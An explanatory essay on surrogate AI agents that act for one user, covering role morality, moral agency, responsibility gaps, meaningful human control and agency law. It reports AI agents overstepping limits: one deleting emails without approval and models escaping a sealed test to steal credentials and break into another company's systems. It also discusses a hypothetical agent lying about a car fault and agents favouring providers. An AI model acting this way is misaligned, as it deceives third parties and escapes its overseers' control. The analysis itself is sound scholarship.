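# Surrogate agents: artificial moral agents that act for a single user

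## What a surrogate agent is

A surrogate agent is an artificial agent, usually a computer program, that acts on behalf of one person. It pursues that person's interests rather than its own, within the limits of a role, as a lawyer or stockbroker does for a client. The philosophers Deborah Johnson and Thomas Powers proposed this model in 2008 for thinking about the morality of computers. Their proposal belongs to a longer discussion of artificial moral agents, machines whose behaviour people want to hold to moral standards. Philosophers still disagree about whether such a machine could itself be responsible for anything. Johnson and Powers's examples were programs that prepared tax returns or searched the web. AI agents now buy, negotiate and write letters for their users, so the model has practical uses it lacked in 2008.

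### Acting for a client

A stockbroker sells a client's shares when the client asks her to. She may tell the client that selling is foolish, but the client owns the shares and makes the decision. She is a surrogate agent, as are a lawyer who defends a client in court and a manager who books concerts for a singer. The person a surrogate agent acts for and answers to is the agent's *principal*. Other people affected by the agent's actions, such as the buyer of the shares, the opposing side in the lawsuit or the hall that books the singer, are *third parties*. The agent does not work for them, but that doesn't mean she may treat them as she likes.

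Johnson and Powers, in *Computers as Surrogate Agents*, call the kind of moral agency that surrogates have *role morality*. Moral philosophy usually starts from a person with her own desires and interests, and morality limits how she may pursue them because other people have interests too. A broker at work fits that account badly because she pursues her client's interests. Johnson and Powers say that her personal stake is in fulfilling her role, which consists in serving someone else. The role also changes what she may and must do. A defence lawyer may argue for an acquittal that she would not vote for as a juror, and she must keep secrets that a neighbour would be free to repeat. In some legal systems, as Tollon notes in *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines?*, she may not represent clients whose interests conflict.

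Clients also let their agents make some decisions. In *Artefactual Agency and Artefactual Moral Agency*, Johnson and Noorman (2014) describe a literary agent who looks for a publisher and negotiates a contract. The writer cannot list every move in advance, since nobody knows what the publisher will offer. So the agent, unlike a messenger, uses her own judgement, her knowledge of the trade and her sense of what the writer wants. The writer may still limit the agent's authority, for instance by letting her settle only the preliminary terms.

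### The proposal of 2008

Much of the earlier debate about computers and morality was about whether a machine could become so intelligent that people would hesitate to switch it off, or would hold it responsible for good and evil deeds. There was even a proposal for a "moral Turing test" to identify such machines, named after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. The abstract and publisher's summary of Johnson and Powers's chapter outline their objection, which is that this debate assumes a moral agent is an individual who has a first-person point of view and acts on her own desires. On that assumption, a computer can be a moral agent only if it is a person, and it can be a person only if it has something comparable to human intelligence, rationality or consciousness. Johnson and Powers instead ask how far a computer working for its user resembles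 a human being working for a client.

The new question is much easier to investigate. Nobody knows how to establish that a program has desires, but one can find out what a user asked it to do, what she told it and what limits she set. However, the human broker was already a moral agent with a conscience before she took the job, and she can refuse an outrageous request or resign. No one has shown that a program has anything similar apart from its role. The comparison therefore applies the structure of the broker's role to a program, but leaves open what would serve as the program's conscience.

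The structure carries over fairly well to software. Powers (2013), in *On the Moral Agency of Computers*, names tax-preparation software as a program to which the idea of surrogate agency applies. A client hires an accountant to get a correct tax return, and a user runs the software for the same reason. Both the accountant and the program depend on information from the person they serve, such as her salary and receipts. Both also work under constraints, so neither may invent a deduction, even if the client would welcome it. Johnson and Powers build on these three parallels.

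Computer agents are less like human agents when it comes to keeping information up to date. A human agent often has that duty herself. An accountant who hears that a tax rule has changed should look it up, and she should ask about an entry that seems to be missing. Johnson and Powers write that the adequacy of a computer agent's information depends on the program and on the person whose interests it serves. If the user types in last year's salary, the program will calculate correctly from the wrong number, and it is not obvious whether the program or the user has failed. A competent accountant also has some idea of who may see a client's file. Johnson and Powers wonder whether a program can "know" when it should disclose facts about its client to, say, a government or a marketing agency.

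Society also holds human agents to standards of diligence (how carefully they work) and authority (what the client has empowered them to do). A broker who forgets an order until the price has fallen has failed in diligence. If she buys shares with money that the client told her to keep in cash, she has exceeded her authority, even if the shares are good. The client can sue over either failure, and a court can find the broker liable, but no one can sue a tax program. Johnson and Powers infer that people should develop standards of diligence and authority for computer agents, perhaps before putting them to work.

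Advances in software affect only one of these two differences. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, describes AI agents that read instructions, call on other software, revise their plans and check their progress until the task seems complete. An agent like that can look up the new tax rule. If gathering information fell to the user only because the program could not do it, that reason has largely gone, and the remaining question is how much searching a user may fairly expect. The difference over lawsuits never depended on the software's lack of skill, so better software does not remove it.

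Johnson and Noorman point to a further difference, which is that people hand over responsibility along with a task when they delegate to another person, but hand over only the task when they delegate to an artefact. Another person can take on responsibility because they can discuss the goal and renegotiate it. The artefacts Johnson and Noorman have in mind follow well-defined rules, and their behaviour varies only in ways nobody minds, like a clock that runs a few milliseconds off. If the clock's hands turn backwards, we say that it has malfunctioned, not that it is irresponsible. This description of delegation to machines is dated, since an AI agent that composes its own messages varies in ways that matter a great deal to its user, and it can ask her what she meant. The conclusion about responsibility may still hold, because being able to ask a question does not make an agent answerable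 for the result.

### Contribution, acting for, autonomy

The word "agent" is ambiguous, and Johnson and Noorman's chapter is largely an attempt to clarify it. They find three conceptions of agency in writing about machines.

The weakest sense of agency is causal contribution. An artefact is an agent in this sense if it makes a difference to what happens, as a playpen does when it keeps a child safe. Johnson and Noorman add that artefacts make such differences only in combination with the people who design and use them.

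In a stronger sense, an agent *acts for* someone. A traffic light does the work of a police officer at a crossroads, and some programs learn a reader's tastes and search the news on the reader's behalf. Johnson and Noorman regard talk of machines acting for people as a metaphor that helps show what a machine is for but risks hiding what it lacks. Tax software, for example, does some of the same work as a tax accountant but differs from one in important ways.

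The remaining conception is autonomy, which has two meanings. Engineers call a system autonomous when it runs without immediate human control. Moral philosophers mean the capacity to choose freely how to act, which they treat as the basis of responsibility and rights. Johnson and Noorman accept that machines can be autonomous in the engineers' sense, but warn against inferring moral autonomy from it. Tollon would rather drop the word. He argues that a system's independence from its developers is doubtful because they keep taking it back for repairs and restarting it, and that the moral sense of the word brings the dispute about free will into a discussion of software. His objections may be sound, but they barely weaken the idea of a surrogate, which requires only that the user does not approve every step. That condition is easy to check.

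A surrogate belongs under *acting for*, but that category is too broad because it also includes things that have no client. Johnson and Noorman say that a traffic light acts on behalf of the regulators and engineers who placed it at the crossroads, and that a landmine acts on behalf of the people who laid it. A surrogate must also pursue the interests of a single principal, have some choice of means, and stand in the principal's place when dealing with other people. These conditions distinguish surrogates from some related kinds of agent.

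A hammer is a tool that contributes only causally. Tollon, following Johnson's earlier work, contrasts it with a search engine, which contains the specification of a task because programmers put it there. This difference is real, but the intentions built into a machine are the programmer's own, and a machine can contain many of them without serving any particular user.

Advisers are harder to tell apart from surrogates, since an adviser may know the client's interests just as well and be just as devoted to them. A program that recommends a price to a seller is an adviser, because she still has to make the offer herself. If the program sends the offer, it has acted in her place as a surrogate, and the buyer may already be relying on it. A surrogate's mistake can therefore harm a third party directly, whereas the client has a chance to reject bad advice before it does.

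An agent with goals of its own also differs from a surrogate in a way that the engineers' notion of autonomy doesn't capture. Ferreira calls an agent autonomous if no one holds a *mandate* over it, wherever its goals came from and whoever owns it. A mandate is an authorisation that defines what the agent may do on the holder's behalf, and the holder can revoke it. His example of an autonomous agent is a program that learns a game by playing against itself. A coding agent that completes a task for a developer is delegated, even if it works for hours unattended. Ferreira writes from a company, Wyrde AI, and offers a theory without experiments, so his scheme is best taken as a set of definitions. They are useful because they separate how independently an agent works from whose agent it is.

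Other writers had already allowed that an agent can work alone and still be someone's agent. Technology and Society's *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* (2017) includes a passage in which the computer scientists Mamdani and Pitt describe an agent that "acts autonomously as its owner's surrogate". They say the owner doesn't have to approve every action but takes responsibility for all of them. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) gives the example of a driverless taxi. The passenger controls the destination but gives up control over how the taxi gets there, because the taxi would be useless to her if she had to specify every action along the way.

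### A thermostat, a trading bot and an AI agent

The three parallels of 2008 are necessary features of a surrogate, but they are not sufficient to define one. Johnson and Noorman discuss the thermostat in Johnson's own refrigerator, which detects the temperature and signals other parts to raise or lower it. One might describe the refrigerator as an autonomous agent acting on her behalf, and it has all three parallels: the goal is cold food, Johnson supplies information when she turns the dial, and the dial's range is a constraint. But the thermostat does not meet the other conditions. It has only one response to each reading, so it has no means to choose among, and it deals with nobody on Johnson's behalf.

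A trading bot is a surrogate agent in a very narrow role. Tollon describes how clients who once phoned a stockbroker now trade through an online platform, and how in cryptocurrency markets the human operator may set only a few parameters and leave the buying and selling to a bot. The bot spends the operator's money, chooses when to trade, and deals with strangers who gain or lose by it. A good broker might learn that her client is about to retire and suggest fewer risks, but the bot can't do this because it works only from its parameters. The exchange's own computer, which matches buyers with sellers, also does part of what brokers used to do, but it isn't a surrogate because it works for both sides of every trade rather than for a single principal.

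An AI agent with access to its user's accounts has a broader role. Ferreira imagines a personal agent that follows its user's work, messages and health through the day. Within a short time it receives a critical warning from a system at work, a burst of family messages about a school event, and an alert that the user has not moved for hours. He thinks it should raise the warning at once, hold the health alert until there is a pause, and summarise the messages later. If the messages had been about one of the children going to hospital, they would have come first. The agent can't work out this order from the signals alone. Unlike the thermostat and the bot, it needs some understanding of what matters to this particular user. If it can also send messages and make payments in her name, it meets every condition for being a surrogate.

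However, it meets them only in relation to her. If the same software answers enquiries for an online shop, it acts for the shop, and the person typing questions is a third party. "Surrogate" names a relation between an agent and a principal, so inspecting a program alone cannot settle whether it is a surrogate. The relation also involves the agent's *provider*, the company that builds or runs it, whose interests may differ from the user's. In Ferreira's scheme, a customer may hold the mandate while a vendor operates the agent. The customer can then end the agent's authority to act for her, and the vendor can shut it down.

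### The used car

Suppose a woman leaves the sale of her used car to an AI agent. She gives it access to her email and to her account on a used-car website. She wants at least £4,000 and wants the car gone by the end of the month. She knows from a mechanic that the gearbox is faulty. His report is in her inbox, but her instructions to the agent do not mention the fault. The agent writes the advertisement, answers enquiries and has her permission to agree a price. A buyer then asks whether anything is wrong with the car.

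The owner is the principal here, the buyer is a third party, and the company that runs the agent is the provider. An adviser would draft a reply for the owner to review, but this agent can send one itself. Because it can search her email, it may also know about the gearbox, although she never mentioned it.

The agent's answer could serve the owner, the buyer or the provider. Silence about the gearbox would help the owner, at least until the buyer found out, but it would cost the buyer money. The provider also has a stake, perhaps in a quick sale or in a reputation for honest agents. A human agent in the same position would owe the owner loyalty but would not be free to say whatever helped the owner.

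It is also unclear what the agent's behaviour should match. If the owner were writing the reply herself, she might well lie because she needs the money. But she might sincerely say she wants her agent to treat people honestly if asked about it in general terms. The agent can copy what she does, predict what she would do, or aim at what she would approve of after some thought, and these may lead to different replies to the same buyer. *Behavioural matching* means making an agent's choices agree with its principal's in any of these ways.

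Finally, anyone judging the agent has to decide what to examine. They can tell from the reply whether the agent told the truth about the gearbox, but they have to look elsewhere to learn whether the website requires sellers to declare faults, whether the buyer will have the car inspected before he pays, or whether ten thousand other sellers are using the same agent to sell their cars.

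## Whether a surrogate is a moral agent, and who answers for it

Suppose the agent selling the car tells the buyer that the gearbox is fine. The buyer pays £4,000, and the gearbox fails a week later. If a human agent had read the mechanic's report and sent that reply, she would have lied, and the buyer could blame her as well as the owner. He can blame the program only if it is a moral agent. If it isn't, either a person is responsible for the reply or nobody is.

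### Johnson's argument

Johnson, in *Computer systems*, argued in 2006 that no computer is or ever could be a moral agent by itself. She starts from what she calls the traditional account, which reserves moral evaluation for *action*, meaning behaviour that someone chooses for reasons. A sneeze is not an action. She takes the details from unpublished work with Powers, and on their account behaviour must meet five conditions to be an action that morality can judge:

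1. The agent has an internal state that consists of mental states, such as beliefs and desires, and one of these is an *intending to act*.
2. The agent does something outwardly, for instance by moving her body.
3. The internal state causes the outward behaviour and directs it rationally at some state of the world.
4. The behaviour has an effect outside the agent.
5. The effect falls on a *moral patient*, someone or something that the behaviour can harm or help.

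Johnson thinks computers can meet every condition except the one about mental states. A running program's internal states cause it to change the pixels on a screen or send a signal to another machine. The signal may harm someone by turning off a life-support machine. The car agent meets the same conditions, since its processing produces an email that costs the buyer money.

Johnson denies that computers have mental states, but her argument depends mostly on the intending to act. In her example, John and Jack both believe that Mary is about to do something reprehensible, both want her to stop, and both see a gun. John shoots and Jack doesn't. Their beliefs and desires are identical, so Johnson explains the difference by John's intending to act, which comes from his freedom. She admits that this freedom is somewhat mysterious, but holds that morality and accountability make no sense without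 it. Once people have built a machine and put it to work, it behaves from necessity, so even if its states were mental, none of them would be an intending of this kind.

One might object that some programs are not so predictable, since a neural network can learn behaviour that its programmers do not understand. Johnson replies that nobody can know whether this unpredictability resembles human freedom in the respect that matters morally. That may be true, but it does not support her conclusion that a computer can never be a moral agent. If nobody can know whether two things are alike, nobody can know that they differ, let alone that they always will. Her reply supports only the weaker claim that no one has good grounds for calling a computer a moral agent. That may be enough for the buyer, who would need some positive reason to blame a program.

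Johnson calls artefacts such as computers *moral entities*, meaning that they make a moral difference through what their makers designed them to do, although they are not moral agents. Designers build a computer to respond to inputs in certain ways, and she calls this built-in directedness its *intentionality*, the philosophers' word for being about or aimed at something. She imagines a landmine that kills a child many years after a battle. Neither the designers nor the soldiers intended to kill that child, but their intentions explain why the mine was in the field and why it exploded. The death is therefore unlike one caused by a falling rock, which has no intentionality. A car-selling agent that its provider has tuned to close sales quickly is a moral entity even before anyone uses it.

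### Agency without mental states

Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders had already rejected the demand for mental states in 2004. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) explains that their method is to choose a *level of abstraction*, a way of describing something in order to predict and explain its behaviour. At a low level, the car agent is a long series of calculations and does not look like an agent. At the level of its messages, it exchanges offers with buyers, sends replies unprompted, and changes its approach when bids are low. Floridi and Sanders count a system as a moral agent, even without free will, if it is interactive, autonomous and adaptive in this way at a suitable level.

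Floridi and Sanders also separate accountability from responsibility. A dog can save a life or wreck a sofa, and people correct or punish dogs without thinking them morally responsible. Floridi and Sanders would treat artificial agents similarly. If the car agent misleads buyers, people can modify or delete it, even when they cannot work out which human was at fault.

Deleting the agent is a sensible way to prevent another lie, but it does not repay the buyer. Johnson objects that descriptions that leave out the people who design and use a computer are irrelevant to whether it is a moral agent. How much that objection matters depends on what the description is for. An account of the messages alone works well for predicting the agent's next reply, but it does not help determine who owes the buyer money.

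Calling the program an agent need not relieve anyone of responsibility, either. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *The ethics of designing artificial agents*, consider agents that work from a table. If the table is fixed, they say, the agent is not a moral agent and its designer bears full responsibility for what it does. If the agent can rewrite the whole table, and so learns enough to meet Floridi and Sanders's criteria, the designer still has strong moral responsibility.

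Part of this disagreement is about what "moral agent" means. In *Varieties of Artificial Moral Agency and the New Control Problem*, Arvan (2022) notes that on the weakest reading a moral agent only has to be able to conform to moral requirements, while stronger readings require it to act for moral reasons or to be answerable for its conduct. He proposes using "artificial moral agent" as a term of art for the machines people want to keep under control and in line with human values, and leaving aside which of them are really moral agents. He also describes a survey which found that ordinary people readily call an unsophisticated AI's act wrongful, but tend to blame an AI only if it understands other minds. Floridi and Sanders's distinction fits the first result well. The second suggests that people might come to blame a machine too, if it seemed to understand them.

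### Reasons of the computer's own

Powers, who worked out the five conditions with Johnson, argued in 2013 that a computer could one day be a moral agent in much the traditional sense. He relies on the philosopher Donald Davidson's theory of action, in which the desire and belief behind an action both cause and explain it. Smith might embrace Jones, for example, because he wants to appear warm and believes an embrace will make him appear so. For Powers, a moral agent is anything that acts from its own reasons and thereby harms or benefits a moral patient. A computer would qualify if its own intentional states (states that are about things in the world) caused its behaviour.

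He illustrates this with a computer that kills a man called Jones. People would be tempted to call the computer a moral agent if its representations of Jones's location and of its task, to kill him, produced the lethal behaviour, but not if a power surge had flipped some switches. Similarly, the car agent may have found the mechanic's report and denied the fault because a denial would help the sale, or it may never have opened the report. A developer could partly test this by removing the report from the inbox and seeing whether the reply changes.

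Such a test would show what caused the reply, but Powers also requires the states to be the computer's own and not just meanings the programmers stored in it. He compares computers to children, who get their genes and much of their instruction from their parents and still come to have reasons of their own. He also points out that we can't observe other people's reasons directly and have to rely on what they say and do, so it would be unfair to demand that someone open up a computer and find its reasons inside. These are good answers to anyone who thinks the question absurd, but they don't show that any computer has reasons of its own. The comparison with children relies on our already knowing that they develop such reasons, which we don't know about computers.

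Powers's argument that consciousness is not necessary is weaker. He observes that a book has content without being conscious. But a book's content is there for its readers, and Powers himself says that this kind of content is not enough for agency. The example does not show whether something could have reasons *of its own* without being conscious.

Powers assumes that human beings are entirely material, so they have no special ingredient that a computer must lack. Tollon attacks Johnson's appeal to freedom more directly, saying that it presupposes *libertarianism* about free will, the view that determinism rules out free choice and that some human decisions are free because prior causes do not fix them. Many philosophers are instead compatibilists, who hold that people can act freely even if prior causes determine everything they do. Tollon would rather not put off the debate about machines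 until this one is settled, and he mentions less contentious ideas of autonomy, such as acting in accordance with one's aims or without coercion.

If the compatibilists are right, John is still responsible even if something in his past explains why he shot and Jack didn't. A program would then no longer differ from John in that its history determines what it does. So Tollon's objection removes the more mysterious half of Johnson's case. She could still rely on the other half, her claim that computers have no mental states, which Powers disputes.

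Tollon adds an example of a machine that acts autonomously without being responsible. A military drone flies itself to a location that a human entered, and its strike kills civilians because the location was wrong. The drone carried out the strike autonomously, but no one would blame it for the human's error. This example is easier than the car sale because a human made the mistake before take-off, whereas nobody entered the false sentence in the car sale.

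### The traffic light and the officer

Johnson and Miller (2008), in *Un-making artificial moral agents*, responded to Floridi and Sanders with a different argument, which Tollon reports. They distinguish two kinds of computer model. A *scientific model* has to represent something in the world, and scientists test how accurately it does so. An *operational model* only has to be useful. A trading bot need not reason as a human trader does if it makes money within its limits, and it is often valuable because it calculates better than a person could. Johnson and Miller conclude that performing a human's task does not make a program a moral agent, since counting it as one on that basis would reduce morality to function. For example, a traffic light is not morally the same as a traffic officer who does the same job at a crossroads.

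A traffic officer who sees an ambulance can hold back the other cars, while a simple traffic light goes through its cycle regardless, but engineers could remove this difference in function by giving the light a sensor. Suppose they keep improving the light until it directs traffic exactly as a good officer would. If a pedestrian is then hit because both directions had a green signal, people will ask the engineers what went wrong. If an officer made the same mistake, people would ask her why she waved the car on, and she might feel guilty, apologise or defend herself. This difference would remain however well the light directed traffic, so Johnson and Miller are right that doing the same job does not make two things morally the same.

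The traffic light example does not show that function is irrelevant to morality, though. A defender of Floridi and Sanders can say that explaining oneself, accepting criticism and changing as a result are also functions, and that the traffic light wasn't built to perform them. An AI agent can already produce an explanation and an apology. Whether it means them is again a question about mental states, which the traffic light example doesn't help answer.

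A surrogate also doesn't fit neatly into the distinction between operational and scientific models. The agent is an operational model if it is judged by the price it gets for the car. But if its designers want it to reply as the owner would, they have to compare its replies with hers, which is how a scientific model is tested. Passing that test would make it an accurate model of a moral agent, but, as Johnson insists, representing moral thought does not make a computer an instance of it.

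### Who answers for the lie

If the program can't answer to the buyer, he may turn to the owner, the provider or the designers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, on most accounts a person is responsible for an outcome only if she had some causal influence over it, could have considered the possible consequences, and was free to act otherwise.

If the owner had told the agent to say whatever would sell the car, she would answer for the lie as if she had typed it. But she gave no such instruction. She gave the agent her inbox, perhaps forgetting that the mechanic's report was in it, and never considered what it would say if a buyer asked about faults. She was careless, because she knew about the gearbox and could have foreseen the question. The owner Mamdani and Pitt describe, who takes responsibility for everything her agent does, would pay the buyer back anyway. A person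 can accept a duty to put something right without being to blame for it.

The provider and the designers, who may work for another company, have never heard of this car. But they know, or could find out, how often their agents make false statements when a sale is at stake, and they decided what to test before release. Johnson considers a similar case, a program that plants worms in vulnerable computers and learns better techniques as it goes. Its designer and user may not know exactly what it does. She argues that their ignorance doesn't excuse them, because they took a risk by making and launching something they did not fully understand.

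The philosopher Andreas Matthias thinks this kind of answer has limits. In 2004 he argued that as computer technologies become more complex and people have less direct control over them, it becomes less reasonable to hold those people responsible. He called the result a *responsibility gap*, in which someone ought to answer for what a machine has done but no person meets the conditions for answering.

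A responsibility gap is different from the older *problem of many hands*, in which so many people contributed that it is hard to say who was responsible for what. In the 1980s a computer-controlled radiation machine, the Therac-25, gave six patients massive overdoses, and three of them eventually died. Investigators found software errors, poor testing, a bad interface and an inadequate response to accident reports, so there was plenty of human fault. Many people contributed to the car sale too, but it leaves a responsibility gap only if the owner and the companies all took reasonable care and the agent still deceived the buyer.

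Even if the owner was careless and the provider tested the agent too little, blaming them for that leaves something out, because neither of them told the lie. Tollon mentions the related idea of a "retribution gap", in which people feel a strong urge to punish someone for what a machine did but there is no appropriate human target. The buyer could probably live with that if he got his money back and the provider corrected the agent. He should worry instead about a case in which nobody is obliged to do those things. The owner is at risk too. Madeleine Clare Elish uses the phrase *moral crumple zone* for the people nearest to a machine who absorb the blame for its failures, even though they had little control over it. A user whose name is on the email is in that position.

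### Meaningful human control

Demanding *meaningful human control* is one way to prevent responsibility gaps. The phrase comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. In 2018 the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven gave it an influential definition with two requirements. *Tracking* requires the machine, together with the people and organisations around it, to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts. For example, an image classifier trained only on wolves in snow and huskies in towns may call a wolf in a town a husky, which fails to track a farmer's reason for wanting an alarm. *Tracing* requires that an outcome can be traced back to at least one person who understood the technology well enough to answer for it. That person may have made the crucial decision much earlier, like a drunk driver who can't control the car but chose to drink.

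In *Is Meaningful Human Control Over Personalised AI Assistants Possible?*, Kuilman, Nyholm and colleagues (2025) turn these ideas into requirements for AI agents that manage a person's affairs. The user should know which duties the agent works under, and she should be able to understand what it is doing and ask about it. She or someone else should be able to watch its decisions and intervene. A person should also know what the agent's course of action will lead to.

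The car agent has trouble with tracking because the people involved have conflicting reasons. The owner wants £4,000 by the end of the month, and a false reply to the buyer serves that reason very well. The reply fails at tracking only if the relevant reasons include the buyer's interest in the truth, or the owner's own wish to be honest. Someone has to decide which reasons count before the sale, and Kuilman and colleagues point out that nobody has settled who decides an assistant's duties. In their example, a negotiating agent that takes everything it can get for its user may leave other people worse off, while one that looks after everybody may lose out to a greedier opponent.

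Tracing responsibility is difficult because neither the owner nor the provider has all the relevant knowledge. The owner knows about the gearbox, while the provider knows that agents like hers sometimes say false things to close a sale. Kuilman and colleagues suggest that the user bears more of the fault as an agent becomes more personalised, since she has shaped its behaviour, and that the designer bears more if the agent behaves alike for everyone. Blaming the user more seems fair when she has chosen the agent's settings, but less fair when it has learned to exaggerate from her old emails without telling her.

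Requiring the agent to ask the owner before it says anything about the car's condition would close this gap. She would see the question and approve the answer, so if the answer was false, she would have lied. But for that part of the sale, the surrogate would be an adviser again, and if she has to approve every message, she might as well sell the car herself. Kuilman and colleagues describe the same trade-off, and add that users differ in how well they can understand an agent's plans or step in.

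Alternatively, the provider could stop the agent from denying any fault that appears in the owner's records. The provider would answer for that rule and for whether it works, and the owner would answer for hiding the report. As Kuilman and colleagues note, meaningful human control requires only that someone is in control, and that person need not be the user. The buyer has no reason to object to this arrangement, but the owner might, because the agent acting in her name would follow instructions she can't change.

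Kuilman and colleagues offer a conceptual analysis, without testing any assistant, and conclude that no standards yet exist for measuring one. Meaningful human control is therefore more useful for assigning duties before a sale than for deciding who is to blame afterwards. It can close the responsibility gap only for situations that the owner or provider has anticipated.

### What the surrogate model keeps

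Much of the surrogate model doesn't depend on whether the machine is a moral agent. Johnson and Powers designed it that way, and a program can pursue a user's goal within limits without intending to act. The standards of diligence and authority still apply. People can check whether the agent read the mechanic's report before it answered, and whether the owner had authorised it to agree a price. If it fails either check, they can correct it or take it out of service, as Floridi and Sanders recommend.

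In this model, the surrogate no longer bears a share of the responsibility. A human agent who agrees to sell the car also agrees to answer for how she sells it, and she can refuse to deny the fault. A program can also refuse if its designers built it to, but it is then carrying out the provider's policy, and the provider has to defend the refusal to an annoyed owner.

Role morality changes most if a program can't answer for what it does. Society tolerates a defence lawyer's special permissions partly because she must judge for herself where advocacy ends and deceit begins, and answers for it if she gets it wrong. That justification would not extend to a program that can't answer for anything. The owner was not free to tell the buyer that the gearbox was fine, and having an agent write the email does not change that.

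## Loyalty to one user, and the claims of providers and other people

Judges have spent centuries developing the law of agency, which governs people who act for others. It covers what a broker owes her client, when her promises bind the client, and what the people she deals with may expect of her. It spells out role morality in much more detail than Johnson and Powers's three parallels do. It also shows where a program differs from a broker, which matters most when someone other than the user wants something from the program.

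### Agency in law

The standard American statement of these rules is the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, which the American Law Institute published in 2006. Under its definition, an agency relationship begins when one person, the principal, agrees that another shall act on her behalf and under her control, and the other consents. The relationship is *fiduciary*, meaning that the agent must use her power for the principal's benefit. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) also quotes the Restatement's remark that agency usually involves three parties, since the agent can change the principal's legal position towards someone else. For example, when a human agent accepts the buyer's £4,000, the owner has sold her car.

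A principal spells out only part of an agent's authority, and the agent has to infer the rest. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) imagine a principal who wants a document delivered by ten the next morning for at most $100. The agent finds a courier at $95 and the postal service at $75, and may reasonably choose the courier if the post has been unreliable lately. If the agent spends $150, she has exceeded her authority and may have to pay the extra $50 herself. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) adds that an agent must sometimes ask what the principal meant.

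Loyalty governs how the agent uses her authority. She may not secretly profit from a deal she makes for the principal, help the other side in it, compete with the principal, or use the principal's property or confidential information for anyone else's purposes. An agent who has $10,000 to buy a hundred widgets and finds them for $9,000 can't keep the difference. She must also tell the principal facts that the principal would want to know. A car owner can give her agent three lines of instructions instead of thirty pages because the duty is general enough that she doesn't have to forbid every way of exploiting a gap in them.

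Third parties have some protection too. If the owner lets her agent appear to have the power to agree a price, she may have to honour that price even if she privately told the agent to check first. An agent who conceals that she is working for somebody else can become liable on the contract herself. Kolt also cites an English treatise on agency for the rule that an agent must deal honestly with third parties as well as with her principal, so the law limits what even a loyal agent may do for her principal.

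### Why the analogy fails for software

Riedl and Desai point out that software, unlike a human agent, doesn't agree to work under a principal's control. The Restatement also requires an agent to be a person or an organisation that can hold rights and obligations, which rules software out.

A program doesn't fear penalties either. Clients keep human agents loyal partly by sharing profits with them and partly by being able to sue them, and both methods depend on the agent wanting money. Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who says that if engineers made a program care about its own resources, they would create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to prevent.

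Kolt also argues that incentives often address the wrong problem, because AI agents tend to cause harm through incompetence, such as misstating a company's policy to a customer, rather than through disloyalty. This is true of many failures, but not all. A car agent that denies the gearbox fault to close the sale may be competently pursuing the goal somebody gave it, and a more capable agent might lie more convincingly.

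Desai and Riedl would use agency law to identify harms and software engineering to prevent them. Most online purchases go through an API, a fixed channel through which one program sends requests to another. An API can refuse a payment above the user's credit limit, and a bank can often reverse a mistaken one. These safeguards can work better than suing a human agent after she has spent the money, but they cover only acts that pass through such a channel. Riedl and Desai acknowledge that an agent may make promises or negotiate before any contract reaches an API, and the email about the gearbox is one such case.

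Agents also exceed their authority in ways that no spending limit would catch. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, describes a security researcher at Meta who told her agent to recommend emails for deletion and wait for her approval. She reported that it deleted them instead. The brief also covers a larger case that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which its models escaped from a sealed-off test, stole credentials and broke into the internal systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

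Genasci Smith and colleagues argue that the companies that develop and deploy agents should owe the duty of loyalty, because software has no legal personality and no assets to pay a judgment with. They doubt that courts would impose this duty on their own. Under agency law, a principal is expected to control her agent directly, and a user doesn't have that kind of control over the company behind her software. They conclude that legislators or regulators would have to create the duty.

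### The provider's claim

The companies that provide agents have interests of their own. Riedl and Desai imagine a shopper who asks an agent to find an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 from one seller and $450 from another, and buys it for $450 because the agent's provider has a deal with that seller. The shopper gets what she asked for within her budget, and she may never learn about the cheaper offer. A human agent who did this would have breached the duty of loyalty.

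The provider could arrange this through the *system prompt*, instructions that a company adds to the user's own. The model normally ranks them above the user's instructions, and the user usually can't see them. The program would not be pursuing its own interest, so someone looking for selfish motives in the software would miss the problem.

In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) use the term *platform agents* for agents that serve the companies controlling them. They distinguish a representative, who acts for one party as a lawyer should, from a go-between, who moves between several as a matchmaker does. Intermediaries also differ in whose interests they advance and how much they control what the parties can do. Kapoor and colleagues think today's platforms are go-betweens that serve themselves and largely set the terms on which people meet. They expect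 platform agents to do the same with far more knowledge of each user. Such an agent could favour the company's own products or those of paying vendors, and users who no longer searched for products themselves would be unlikely to notice. An agent that had learned a person's habits over several years would also be hard to leave.

Their alternative is the *agent advocate*, which a user controls and which acts only in her interests. It might run on her own computer or in an encrypted private cloud. Kapoor and colleagues don't expect the market to produce such agents by default, because platform companies already have the users and the data on how people work, and need to recoup the billions they have invested in AI. They therefore call for public access to computing power and independent models, common technical standards, and regulation that stops platforms from shutting out competitors.

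Suppose the used-car website supplies both the owner's agent and the buyer's agent. It might then know the owner's minimum of £4,000 and the buyer's maximum of £4,600, and earn a fee only if they agree. It would have no reason to get either of them a good price, whereas two separate advocates would each be bargaining for one of them.

Running an agent on the user's own machine would make it harder for a company to watch her or secretly give the agent instructions. It would not make the agent loyal, because a model keeps whatever preferences it acquired in training. In *DarkBench*, Kran and colleagues (2025) tested 14 language models with 660 prompts and found that some favoured their developers' own products. The study tested answers in conversation and did not involve purchases.

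Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, had AI agents choose products in a mock online shop and randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels. The agents tended to avoid products marked as sponsored and to prefer those the platform endorsed. Sellers could also gain substantial market share by slightly changing a product description to suit AI buyers. Nobody had told the agents to favour these sellers, so an agent can let its user down without any secret deal. Neither experiment tested an agent with a hidden commission, as in Riedl and Desai's example.

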